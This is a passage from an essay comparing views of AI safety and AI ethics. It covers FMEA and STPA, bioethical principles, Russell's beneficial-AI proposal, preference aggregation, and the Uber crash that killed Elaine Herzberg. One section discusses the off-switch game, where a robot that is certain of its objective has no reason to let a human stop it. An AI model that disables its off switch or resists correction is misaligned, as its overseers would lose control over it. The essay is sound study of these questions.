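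Some governments have already used the term "safety" broadly. According to *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024), the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as matters of safety, in line with conventional safety science.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude from AI safety not only the questions of power, legitimacy and justice for past victims mentioned earlier, but also research on how AI could help people flourish, for example through new forms of political representation, and some work on explaining decisions. If a bank tells a rejected applicant what would have changed the outcome, the applicant understands the decision better and may have a way to appeal, even if the explanation does nothing to prevent future harm. A project can belong to several fields, so leaving something out of safety does not mean that safety researchers may ignore it.

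### Safety engineering applied to social harm

If social harms are safety problems, the methods of safety engineers should be of some use against them. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies whether two of these methods could help.

In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), engineers break a product or process into its functions and identify how each could fail. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings and deal with the highest results first. In an invented example for a court's risk score, a server fault that leaves the judge without a score might get 3 × 4 × 1 = 12, since everyone would notice at once. A risk score that reflects heavier policing in some districts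 might get 8 × 6 × 9 = 432, since it could keep people in jail for years before anyone saw the pattern.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to avoid. Engineers diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back, then look for unsafe actions, including actions that come too late or not at all. A system can cause a loss even when every component works properly. In the court example, the diagram would show a gap in the information that judges receive. They may learn that someone they released was arrested again (a miss), but they can never learn that someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble (a false alarm).

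The interviewees agreed that both methods would bring order to work that was often improvised. Many liked the way STPA begins with the people affected, and they found FMEA closer to what they already did. They also saw problems:

- FMEA pays little attention to the society in which people use the system, so someone has to supply that knowledge separately.
- STPA replaces social life with a simplified diagram, which can be wrong.
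- Neither method has a clear starting point for a general-purpose model with thousands of possible uses.
- Scoring a risk requires some idea of its likelihood, and one researcher said that nobody could tell whether some social harms were 10% or 90% likely.

Participants also wanted to know whose losses to count. A product team might give biased detention a severity score of 8 if it considered the losses to defendants, but only 2 if it considered the company's legal bills. The lower score would cut the total from 432 to 108, so someone has to decide whose losses count before the team calculates it.

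This is modest evidence. The participants were not safety engineers. They heard about each method for roughly five minutes, with a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, then discussed it for another ten. Nobody used either method on a real project, so the study shows that the methods appealed to people who might use them, but not whether the methods reduce social harm. An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, with eight participants, had concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

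Rismani and colleagues conclude that such methods are necessary but not enough, because they cannot show whether a technology is good for society. Their example is software that classifies people by gender from their data. Engineers might make it slightly safer, but that would not answer people who object to any machine deciding their gender.

### Non-maleficence as one principle among several

On the safety-within-ethics view, avoiding harm is one of several things that ethics requires. Ethicists call this requirement non-maleficence and often borrow it from bioethics, whose four long-standing principles are doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) examined 47 principles from six prominent statements on AI. They found that the four bioethical principles cover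 all 47 when combined with a fifth, explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it.

Doing good and avoiding harm are different demands, because a company that builds nothing avoids harm but does no good. The six statements also differ on what the harms are. Five of them include privacy, and one, the Asilomar AI Principles, warns of an arms race and of AI that improves itself. Floridi and Cowls discuss discrimination under justice rather than under avoiding harm. In their scheme, a robotaxi that injures someone and a risk score that discriminates violate different principles of the same ethics.

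A larger survey shows less tidy boundaries. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies, and sorted their contents under 11 principles. These were the most common:

| Principle | Guidelines that include it, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence, including safety and security | 60 |
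| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence | 41 |

Jobin and colleagues classified safety under the ethical principle of non-maleficence, which makes it part of ethics in their scheme. But where the guidelines they reviewed specify harms, these are mostly discrimination, violations of privacy and bodily injury. Discrimination therefore appears under both justice and non-maleficence, and privacy is a separate principle even though violating it also counts as a harm.

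Such counts show how organisations talk about ethics, not which account is correct. More than a third of the guidelines came from the United States and Britain, and companies wrote more of the 84 guidelines than any other kind of body. No principle appeared in all 84. A follow-up for the Council of Europe (2020) covered 116 documents and again found no principle common to all, though agreement was growing on five, including non-maleficence.

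The view has better support than the popularity of its principles. The obvious reason for a carmaker to spend money preventing injuries it will never have to pay for is that people matter and the company owes them care, which is a moral reason. Varshney and Alemzadeh seem to accept this, since they close their paper on safety by calling non-harm "the first ethical duty".

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that safety is necessary but not sufficient for social good. For example, software might reject a job applicant for reasons that correlate with her race or gender, even if it has no bugs and no hacker has interfered with it. She may be unable to prove what happened, because the software doesn't explain its decisions. Deepak P. worries that governments and companies, which tend to look for visible failures, would call such a system safe and so make it seem respectable.

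The example supports the broad-safety view at least as well. Deepak P. calls the applicant "unquestionably harmed", and if she is, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count her case as a safety problem. Deepak P.'s complaint is about officials who use "safety" narrowly. It would count against the broad view only if the applicant had been wronged without being harmed, as in the cases of harmless discrimination discussed in the previous section.

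### Who decides what is safe

In a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argue that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety is inadequate. They call for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies software together with the people and institutions around it. When they wrote, large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models.

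The question in their title applies to any safety target. Engineers can tell a county how many people it would needlessly detain, and how many crimes it would prevent, at each possible cut-off on a risk score, but someone still has to choose the cut-off. If the software vendor chooses it, defendants and crime victims have no say in a decision that affects them, even if every calculation is right. Lazar later described safety as one of the "normative goals" that people set for AI, in a Stanford Ethics in Society account of a workshop. According to the same account, much work on AI safety notably omits community advocacy groups.

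*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) goes further, arguing that a system cannot be safe for everyone it affects unless citizens keep taking part in decisions about it. It proposes formal channels for dissent before, during and after the choice of values. For a county's risk score, these might be a hearing before the purchase, a way for defendants' lawyers to object to the cut-off, and a review after a year. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that the expertise needed to reduce harm effectively and legitimately is often found outside the companies that develop AI.

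A decision can still be wrong when the people it affects help make it. Public consultation cannot shorten a car's braking distance, and a majority might accept a risk-score cut-off that puts most of the needless detention on a minority. These arguments show that technical work leaves a decision open and that the people affected have a claim to help make it, but they do not show what the decision should be.

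They also don't show that safety engineers neglect society. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* notes that sociotechnical methods have a long history in safety engineering, and STPA is one of them. Lazar and Nelson want to improve AI safety rather than replace it with ethics. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes their editorial as a call for more work on "sociotechnical AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite it in support of broadening the field. The editorial can therefore support either view, depending on whether one stresses its demand for wider safety research or its claim that safety rests on a choice of values.

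### Does "harm" stretch too far?

If safety covered every wrong, an engineer who heard that a system was unsafe would learn only that somebody objected to it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini avoid this by leaving out legitimacy and the rest, but their boundary is hard to maintain. They list the private concentration of power among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety, yet later say that questions about power do not fit naturally into the language of harm. One can reconcile the two statements, because a company that uses its power to raise prices or silence critics harms people. Whether it should have that power at all is a separate question, even if it uses the power kindly.

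This suggests testing for harm by asking who is worse off than they would otherwise have been, and how. A defendant who spends three weeks in jail because of a biased score has clearly been harmed. If nobody reads the score, it does no harm under this test, unless one stretches "harm" to include an insult that the defendant never learns of.

A shared label for two harmful failures helps people prevent them when the failures have a common cause, but it may not help otherwise. Too few examples of people in yellow clothing can make a car miss a construction worker, and too few examples from a minority can make a loan model misjudge its members. An engineer could address both by collecting better data or having the system refer unfamiliar cases to a person. Surnames in the Indian loan project were a different problem. They made the predictions more accurate but the decisions less fair, so a developer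 who was good at reducing error would have made the unfairness worse.

The broad-safety view therefore does not make the word "harm" meaningless, provided its supporters accept a limit like this one. The view is most useful where physical and social harms have the same causes, and least useful where fairness conflicts with accuracy.

### Does ethics give engineers a target?

Engineers might fear that treating safety as part of ethics would replace testable specifications, such as "stop within 40 metres on a wet road", with principles that can't be tested, such as "respect human dignity". According to the Council of Europe, ethics guidelines tend to agree on generic principles but disagree sharply about what to do in practice. Some of Rismani and colleagues' interviewees used their companies' published principles as a starting point, but found them too abstract to help decide which people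 to put first. One manager described teams asking what was "fair enough" and whether they would be liable if they got it wrong.

Engineers can work towards specific technical aims even when safety is treated as part of ethics. In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for British public bodies, Leslie (2019) places safety under sustainability, one of the guide's four ethical principles, and sets four aims for technical teams: accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. Accuracy, for example, is the share of cases in which a model gives the correct output, and anyone with suitable data can measure it. Similarly, building codes exist because of moral concern for occupants, and an engineer can still check a beam against a number.

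Leslie even defines the minimum standard of fairness as a kind of safety, called "discriminatory non-harm". It requires representative data, justifiable features, no discriminatory effects on people's lives, and staff trained to use the system without bias. Some of these requirements are easier to check than others. A team can count how many women are in a dataset, but it needs a moral argument to decide whether a parent's criminal record is a justifiable feature in a risk score.

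A system can also meet a technical aim without serving the ethical purpose behind it. A risk score can predict arrests accurately even if police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour. A list of principles gives no instructions for cases where the principles conflict, and Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which ones should take priority. Until someone settles the conflict, engineers have several incompatible targets.

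The broad-safety view has the same gap, although numbers make it harder to see. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that society sets the acceptable rate of accidents, and that people tolerate hundreds of thousands of road deaths a year but only tens in commercial aircraft. The limit of 5/4 in their fairness rule is also a choice, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer it to 6/5.

### What the two views disagree about

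The two views are compatible. Safety can mean preventing harm of every kind, including harm from discrimination, while preventing harm is one part of ethics. Safety then covers some kinds of unfairness, and ethics covers safety along with matters such as legitimacy that safety leaves out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept this, since they define a field by its aim and never claim that harm is all that matters. Floridi and Cowls might prefer to classify discrimination as a matter of justice rather than harm, but a county would have the same reasons to fix a biased risk score either way.

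A real disagreement appears if someone treats minimising harm as the only test of what to do. Suppose 100 defendants have high risk scores, and 12 would commit an assault if released and 88 would not, but nobody can tell which. If detaining a person causes 1 unit of harm and an assault causes 10, detaining all 100 causes 100 units and releasing them all causes 120. A judge who only minimised expected harm would therefore detain everyone.

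Many people would object that the state has no right to jail 88 people for assaults they were never going to commit. A supporter of the calculation could reverse its answer by counting detention as 2 units of harm instead of 1, but the objection would still apply if the judge knew that 1 was correct. On the safety-within-ethics view, the option with the least expected harm can be wrong because it is unjust, so the judge may have to release the defendants and accept the extra 20 units of expected harm.

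## The view that both are failures to be beneficial

Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, thinks researchers have been trying to build the wrong kind of machine. In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, he traces the mistake to how they defined intelligence. They took the idea that people are intelligent insofar as their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and applied it to machines, whose objectives engineers have to supply. Russell would rather build beneficial machines, which he defines as beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that machines, unlike humans, are not entitled to pursue objectives of their own.

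If the aim of AI is to benefit people, safety and ethics look less like extra requirements. The summary in Russell's slides for the talk *Provably Beneficial AI* includes the line "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI". His slides for *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* have "It's not AI Ethics, it's AI" in the same place. An earlier version of *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017) compares AI researchers with civil engineers, who say they design bridges, not "bridges that don't fall down". On this view, a car that hits people and a risk score that mistreats them are both bad AI, since neither does what people want.

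### Objectives that leave something out

In the usual approach, which Russell calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues that this is fine on a simulated Go board, but that in the real world people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. King Midas, for example, got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. A machine with an incomplete objective gives no weight to whatever its designers left out, and a more capable machine can do more damage.

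In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell describes a self-driving car whose passenger asks to go to the airport. Under the standard model, the car's only objective is then to reach the airport, even if the passenger learns that their child is in an emergency room. A human driver would understand that the request was a small part of what the passenger cared about.

Avoiding collisions is also an incomplete objective. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (Quanta Magazine, 2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh says that most people, if asked what they want from a self-driving car, would say collision avoidance, but that they want other things too. Very cautious cars drive slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. Sadigh has often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic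 bag in the wind.

A car can also have the right list of objectives but the wrong penalties for failing to meet them. Suppose the robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath had a penalty of 1,000,000 units for dragging someone and 100 for blocking the lane. It should stay where it is unless the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. If the designers had set the penalty for dragging someone at only 10,000, the car would drive off at any chance below 1 in 100. But wrong penalties do not explain every crash. If faulty software assigns zero probability to a person being there, the car will drive off whatever the penalties are. Russell's definition still covers that car, since nobody could expect it to achieve people's objectives, but his diagnosis of the cause does not.

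A risk score may have the wrong objective because developers train it to predict arrests as a stand-in for crimes. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) describe racially biased parole recommendations and policing software as "social value misalignment", because the systems neither meet the requirements of fairness nor do what a society wants. They discuss this bias alongside Russell's warning about machines whose objectives differ from ours, so they treat unfairness and loss of control as parts of one problem.

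In Russell's example of an ethical failure with a technical cause, a photo classifier labels a person as a gorilla, which is a grave racial insult if the person is Black. He blames the developers' use of a uniform loss, which gives every mistake the same penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an ordinary mistake, 10,000 for this one, and 0.5 for answering "don't know". The software calculates a 99.9% chance that a photo shows a gorilla and a 0.1% chance that it shows a person. With a uniform loss, the label "gorilla" has an expected penalty of only 0.001, so the software applies it. With the true penalties, the expected penalty is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, so "don't know" is the better answer. A safety engineer could use the same method to stop a car from treating a pedestrian as a signpost.

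The diagnosis fits a recommender system less well. Software that maximises clicks can do so by learning what people like, but also by making them more predictable, which is bad for them. The owner may want only clicks, in which case nobody has misstated an objective. The harm then comes from a conflict of interest between the owner and the users, and the owner has no reason to specify a different objective. How well the diagnosis fits therefore depends largely on whose objectives Russell means by "our objectives".

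### A machine that asks first

Russell's remedy has three principles. The machine's only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. It should learn these preferences without adopting them as its own. In Russell's example from *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn that the owner wants coffee, but should not want coffee itself.

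Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff but only the human knows what it depends on. Suppose that a household robot could throw out a pile of old papers. Its software gives a probability of 0.6 that the owner wants them gone, which would make the action worth +10, and 0.4 that they are keepsakes, which would make it worth −20. The robot has three options:

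- Acting blindly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner will say no if the papers are keepsakes.

Asking can also be best when acting looks good on average. Quanta Magazine describes Russell's example of a robot that can book an expensive hotel room, whose value to the guest could be anywhere from −40 to +60. Booking without asking is worth +10 on average. If all values are equally likely, asking first is worth +18 on average.

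Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proved a general version. Let U be the value of the action to the human. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the robot gains this much by deferring:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from asking the human is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action might be good and might be bad. Pressing an off switch is one way of saying no, so the robot gains nothing by disabling the switch. A robot that is certain of its objective has nothing to learn from the human's answer. If a robot is uncertain but cannot learn more, it may as well act on the average of the possible objectives, so its uncertainty makes no difference.

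The result depends on how good the owner's judgement is. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking about the papers is worth 6 − 14e, so it still beats doing nothing unless the owner is wrong more than about 43% of the time. If the robot's software puts the probability that the owner wants the papers gone at 95%, acting without asking is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the robot should ask only if the owner is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that a robot with too much uncertainty would defer so readily that it would be too inefficient to be useful.

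A car about to hit a pedestrian has no time to ask its passenger what to do. At 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres a second, so it would travel some 40 metres if the passenger took three seconds to answer. Asking the passenger would also leave out the pedestrian, who bears most of the risk. And the car may have no option worth 0, because braking, swerving and carrying on could each hurt someone. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, expects this difficulty wherever machines act faster than people can direct them, and concludes that they must make sound decisions by default. Designers of cars therefore have to find out beforehand what people want. They cannot learn enough by watching human drivers, because behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices that people often face, and emergencies are rare.

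Courts do have time to ask, but a judge's behaviour is hard to interpret. A judge who detains a defendant may fear another crime or bad headlines, or may dislike people like the defendant, and the decision looks the same in each case. Russell accepts that behaviour can mislead. A chess player who makes a losing move does not want to lose, so a machine needs some account of how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that many models treat human mistakes as random noise, whereas psychologists find that people make systematic mistakes.

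### One requirement in place of two

Russell does not set out a formal argument that safety and ethics come to the same thing, but his definitions suggest one:

1. People want AI systems not to injure them or those they care about.
2. People want AI systems to treat them fairly.
3. A safety failure therefore frustrates something that people want, and so does a fairness failure.
4. A system is beneficial to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve what people want.
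5. So safety failures and fairness failures are both failures to be beneficial.

Few would dispute that people want to avoid injury. The claim that they want fairness is weaker than it looks, because people who all want fair treatment may want different things, and some would be happy with a system that unfairly favoured them. The argument works only if people want fairness for others as well as for themselves.

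The word "expected" in the definition causes another difficulty. A car may take the best action given everything its makers could have known and still injure a child who runs out from behind a van. If the car was supposed to avoid that injury, the injury is a safety failure, even though the car's actions could be expected to achieve people's objectives. Conversely, a car that ignores red lights on empty streets may injure nobody for a month without being beneficial.

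Even if the argument were sound, it would not show that safety and fairness are the same property. Measles and a broken leg are both failures of health, but a doctor who knew only that a patient was unhealthy would not know which treatment to give. Someone who hears that a risk score is not beneficial still has to find out whether it makes mistakes, treats groups unequally or simply wastes the court's time. Russell still uses both "safe" and "ethical". According to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, he told the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI that humanity could have a world with safe and ethical AI or a world with no AI at all. Purdue University's page on the association describes its mission as ensuring that AI systems work safely and ethically for the benefit of all humanity. In that description,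 benefit is the purpose of both requirements.

### Benefit without safety or fairness, and the reverse

A system can benefit people on balance and still fail some of them. Suppose a city replaces human drivers with automated cars, and road deaths fall from 100 a year to 60. Five of those 60 deaths result from a software fault that the manufacturer knew about and could have repaired cheaply. The cars save 40 lives a year, but those five deaths are still safety failures.

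A defender of Russell's view can reply that benefit comes in degrees. The cars do more good than harm, but they would do even more good if the manufacturer repaired the fault. On this reading, a safety failure makes a system less beneficial than it could be, but not necessarily harmful overall. That seems right for the faulty cars.

The reply works less well for injustice. Gabriel points out that it could be wrong to punish an innocent scapegoat to prevent violence, even if the punishment served the society's collective interest. Software might, for example, advise a court to convict an innocent person because a riot would otherwise kill ten people. If benefit means the greatest total satisfaction of people's interests, this advice would be unjust but beneficial, and the software's makers would make it less beneficial by stopping it from giving such advice.

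Counting a system as beneficial only if every person it affects can expect to gain would rule out convicting the scapegoat, but few public projects could pass this test. A robotaxi service that saves lives across a city would fail it if someone who lives beside the depot and never uses the service may lose a little sleep.

A system can be safe and fair without being beneficial, because it may achieve nothing that people want. A robotaxi that never leaves its garage endangers nobody and treats all pedestrians alike, but it carries no passengers. A risk score that is the same for every defendant doesn't distinguish between races, but it gives the judge no information. Gabriel distinguishes a minimal aim for AI, fitting some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from the larger aim of doing what is best. Russell's definition is closer to the larger aim, so it covers usefulness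 and even human flourishing, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave outside safety.

Benefit on balance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be safe and fair. The argument is still right that injury and unfairness usually reduce a system's benefit, and that designers who consider only one of them will overlook something people want.

### When people's objectives conflict

In the simplest assistance game, the robot serves one human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still begins with a single person who knows the objective. A court's risk score affects at least a judge, a defendant and the public. If its developers treated the judge as the only human in the game, the score would serve the defendant's interests only to the extent that the judge cared about them.

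Russell's slides refer to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows how to combine several people's preferences. Suppose that each person, and the machine as well, follows the standard rules for rational choice under uncertainty, that all of them share the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers any option that everyone prefers. The machine must then maximise a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

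U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose that detaining a defendant, compared with release, is worth −10 to the defendant, +6 to the public and +2 to the judge. With equal weights the total is −2, so the court should release the defendant. If the public's weight is doubled, the total is +4, so the court should detain them. Harsanyi proposed equal weights, arguing that a fair decision-maker should imagine having the same chance of being each person.

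Russell calls utilitarianism a plausible answer for machines that serve many people, but he warns that people could exaggerate their feelings to get a larger share of whatever the machine hands out. He also warns that people might not buy a perfectly impartial machine. In his example, Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot for dinner, and the robot tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and leaves. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* shows that Russell was still asking in February 2025 whether AI systems should follow the preferences of their designer, their user, everybody, or some weighted combination.

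Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone should build a machine to maximise humanity's combined preferences. It is often unclear how to compare one person's gain with another's loss, and no machine could work out the best plan for everybody. No company or government has an incentive to build an impartial machine, so an attempt to build one would more likely impose its creators' values on everyone else.

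They propose that the people affected by each kind of system negotiate standards suited to its role. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, for example, and AI assistants should avoid harmful language. A more demanding version of this approach requires developers to be able to justify the standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. A defendant could reasonably reject a risk score that rose because their parents had neglected them, even if the score made the public slightly safer. The scapegoat could reject punishment on similar grounds. This approach protects individuals better than adding up benefits and harms does, because many small gains cannot simply outweigh one person's serious complaint.

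People may not agree on any standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on a few norms more easily than on a complete ranking of outcomes, and that developers can sometimes use norms people would hypothetically accept. They add that people can often use different systems, each suited to its users. A judge and a defendant can't do this, because they need a single decision about the defendant. If a county relies on hypothetical agreement, someone must estimate what defendants would accept, and may get it wrong.

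### Does fairness reduce to preferences?

A failure to benefit people can explain why unfairness is wrong only if unfair systems frustrate people's preferences. Russell's account has one advantage here over the harm-based account of discrimination, because he takes preferences to cover complete futures, including events people never find out about. Most Black defendants would presumably prefer a future in which no county file adds two points to their scores because of their race. An unread file that does so frustrates that preference, even though it makes no difference to their lives.

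But the wrong then depends on what they happen to prefer. Gabriel gives three reasons not to treat preferences as the final standard:

- People sometimes want things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction.
- People have preferences about how others live, and some want to see others suffer.
- People who have had few opportunities may learn to expect little. A defendant who has never known a fair court may not object to an unfair score, but it is still unfair.

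Adding up people's satisfaction can also favor harming a minority. Suppose 900 residents each gain 1 unit of satisfaction if a court's software is harsher to members of a minority, and the 100 members of the minority each lose 8. The total gain is 900 and the total loss is 800, so the harsher software satisfies preferences better overall.

Russell would have machines give no weight to sadism, pride and envy. If the 900 residents enjoy seeing the minority suffer, that enjoyment would not count. If they exaggerate the danger from the minority, designers could instead use the preferences they would have if they were better informed. But some residents may bear no malice and have the facts right, yet still want courts to go easier on people like themselves. Excluding that preference requires a principle of equal treatment, which nobody can find by adding up preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues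 warn that if most of the people who rate a system's answers are insensitive to some kind of discrimination, a system trained on their ratings will almost certainly cause harm.

Gabriel compares six possible targets for AI. They give different results even in Russell's simple case of a passenger who asks a car to go to the airport:

| Target | What the car might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Drive to the airport, whatever happens on the way |
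| Expressed intentions | Get the passenger to the flight without running anyone over |
| Revealed preferences | Speed, because this passenger usually does |
| Informed preferences | Go to the hospital, because the passenger would want to if they knew their child was there |
| Interests | Keep to a speed that is safe for the passenger, who would rather take the risk |
| Values | Slow down near a school, even if speeding would be better for the passenger |

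Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, which he defines as what the system "morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society". The target can then include justice and rights, so a system that punished scapegoats would no longer qualify. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that this definition is too vague to put into practice. It proposes treating values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else, so that researchers can ask people about them. A researcher could ask judges what they consider when they release someone, but would still have to decide what to do if some of them named the defendant's accent.

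Defining "our objectives" as our moral values would make every injustice a failure to be beneficial, but "beneficial" would then mean little more than "doing what it ought to do". Safety would be one of several moral requirements on the system, which is the same as the safety-within-ethics view. If "our objectives" means what people actually prefer, benefit remains a separate idea, but some unfair systems will count as beneficial.

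Because people reasonably disagree about morality, Gabriel would look for fair ways of choosing principles that they can accept despite their different beliefs. He does not think that designers must first discover the true morality. On this approach, the fairness of the procedure helps justify whatever objectives it produces, so fairness cannot be just one more thing that people want.

### Preferences that the system has shaped

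A recommender can change what people want as well as satisfy it. Suppose a teenager used to enjoy football videos but, after a year of watching what the software chose, now prefers upsetting ones. If the system keeps showing her upsetting videos, it satisfies her current preference, but that is poor evidence that it benefits her, because the system produced that preference. Her clicks may not even show what she prefers now. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that people can click on things that neither benefit them nor reflect their values.

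Designers cannot solve this by forbidding all influence on preferences. Russell notes that newborns lack the rich preferences of adults, so everyone's preferences must come partly from the people and culture around them. A good music teacher, for example, changes what a pupil enjoys. Designers also cannot simply choose a person's earlier self over the later one. In 2022 Russell asked whether a machine should serve a person as they were that year, as they would be in 2035, or some average of the two, and he left the question open.

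He suggests that machines should learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about how their own preferences may change. The teenager might be glad to acquire a taste for jazz by hearing more of it, but object to software that uses her anxiety to keep her watching. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly hold that a good assistant lets a person's values grow through reflection and exploration without manipulating them. They acknowledge that it is not obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Meta-preferences can help, but a system that shapes what people want could also shape which kinds of influence they accept.

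A company could reduce that danger by asking users when they join what kinds of influence they would accept, and keeping to those answers even if their later clicks conflicted with them. This would suit an adult who already knows that late-night scrolling makes them miserable better than an eleven-year-old, who would not have considered her first answers carefully and whose preferences ought to change as she grows up. Somebody else would have to decide which influences were good for her.

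## Pedestrian avoidance: can a safety standard be set without a moral judgement?

Even for pedestrian avoidance, the makers of a self-driving car have to make decisions that are not purely technical: how readily it brakes, how fast it passes a school, and how many injuries are acceptable. This seems the part of AI safety most likely to be purely technical, because pedestrians obviously do not want cars to hit them.

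### From sensor to brake

A self-driving car avoids a pedestrian in four steps:

1. Its sensors detect that something is there. They usually include cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
2. The software classifies the object, for example as a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian.
3. The software predicts the object's path from its type and its recent movements. Cyclists usually ride along a lane, while pedestrians at a crosswalk usually walk across it.
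4. If the predicted path crosses the car's own, the car slows down, steers round the object or brakes hard.

An error in one step carries over into the next. If the software mistakes someone pushing a bicycle across the road for a cyclist, it may predict that they will travel along the lane, and the car may brake too late.

The software's predictions are rarely certain, so its makers set a threshold for how strong the signs of a collision must be before the car brakes hard. With a low threshold, the car fails to brake for fewer real dangers but has more false alarms, such as stops for shadows. Drivers behind do not expect a car to stop suddenly for no visible reason, and some will run into it.

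Suppose a fleet's sensors detect 100,000 ambiguous objects a year, and 100 of them are people about to step in front of a car. Also suppose that the cars hit every person they fail to brake for, and that one in 200 needless emergency stops leads to a rear-end crash.

| Braking threshold | Pedestrians hit | Needless emergency stops | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 5 | 2,000 | 10 |
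| Low | 1 | 20,000 | 100 |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one spares four pedestrians and causes 90 more rear-end crashes. This change reduces total harm only if hitting a pedestrian is worse than 22.5 rear-end crashes (90 ÷ 4). Engineers can measure every number in the table, but they can't measure how many bent bumpers and sore necks are as bad as one pedestrian's injuries.

Better software can sometimes make this choice unnecessary. If an update cut the figures to 3 pedestrians and 1,000 needless stops, it would cause only 5 rear-end crashes. Both harms would be lower than in the middle row, so people could prefer the update without weighing one harm against the other, though its makers would still have to set its threshold.

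### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors and software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own records in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

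| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary at first, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary at first, then along the next lane |
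| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the positions it had recorded so far, and with them the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It also assigned each type of object a typical goal, such as following the lane, but gave no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from someone's movements if it had kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

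The software planned to steer round her 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber was concerned that false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres, so it had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies to let the software check the hazard and the operator take over. No alarm sounded when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to soften the impact. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. The car was going at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her.

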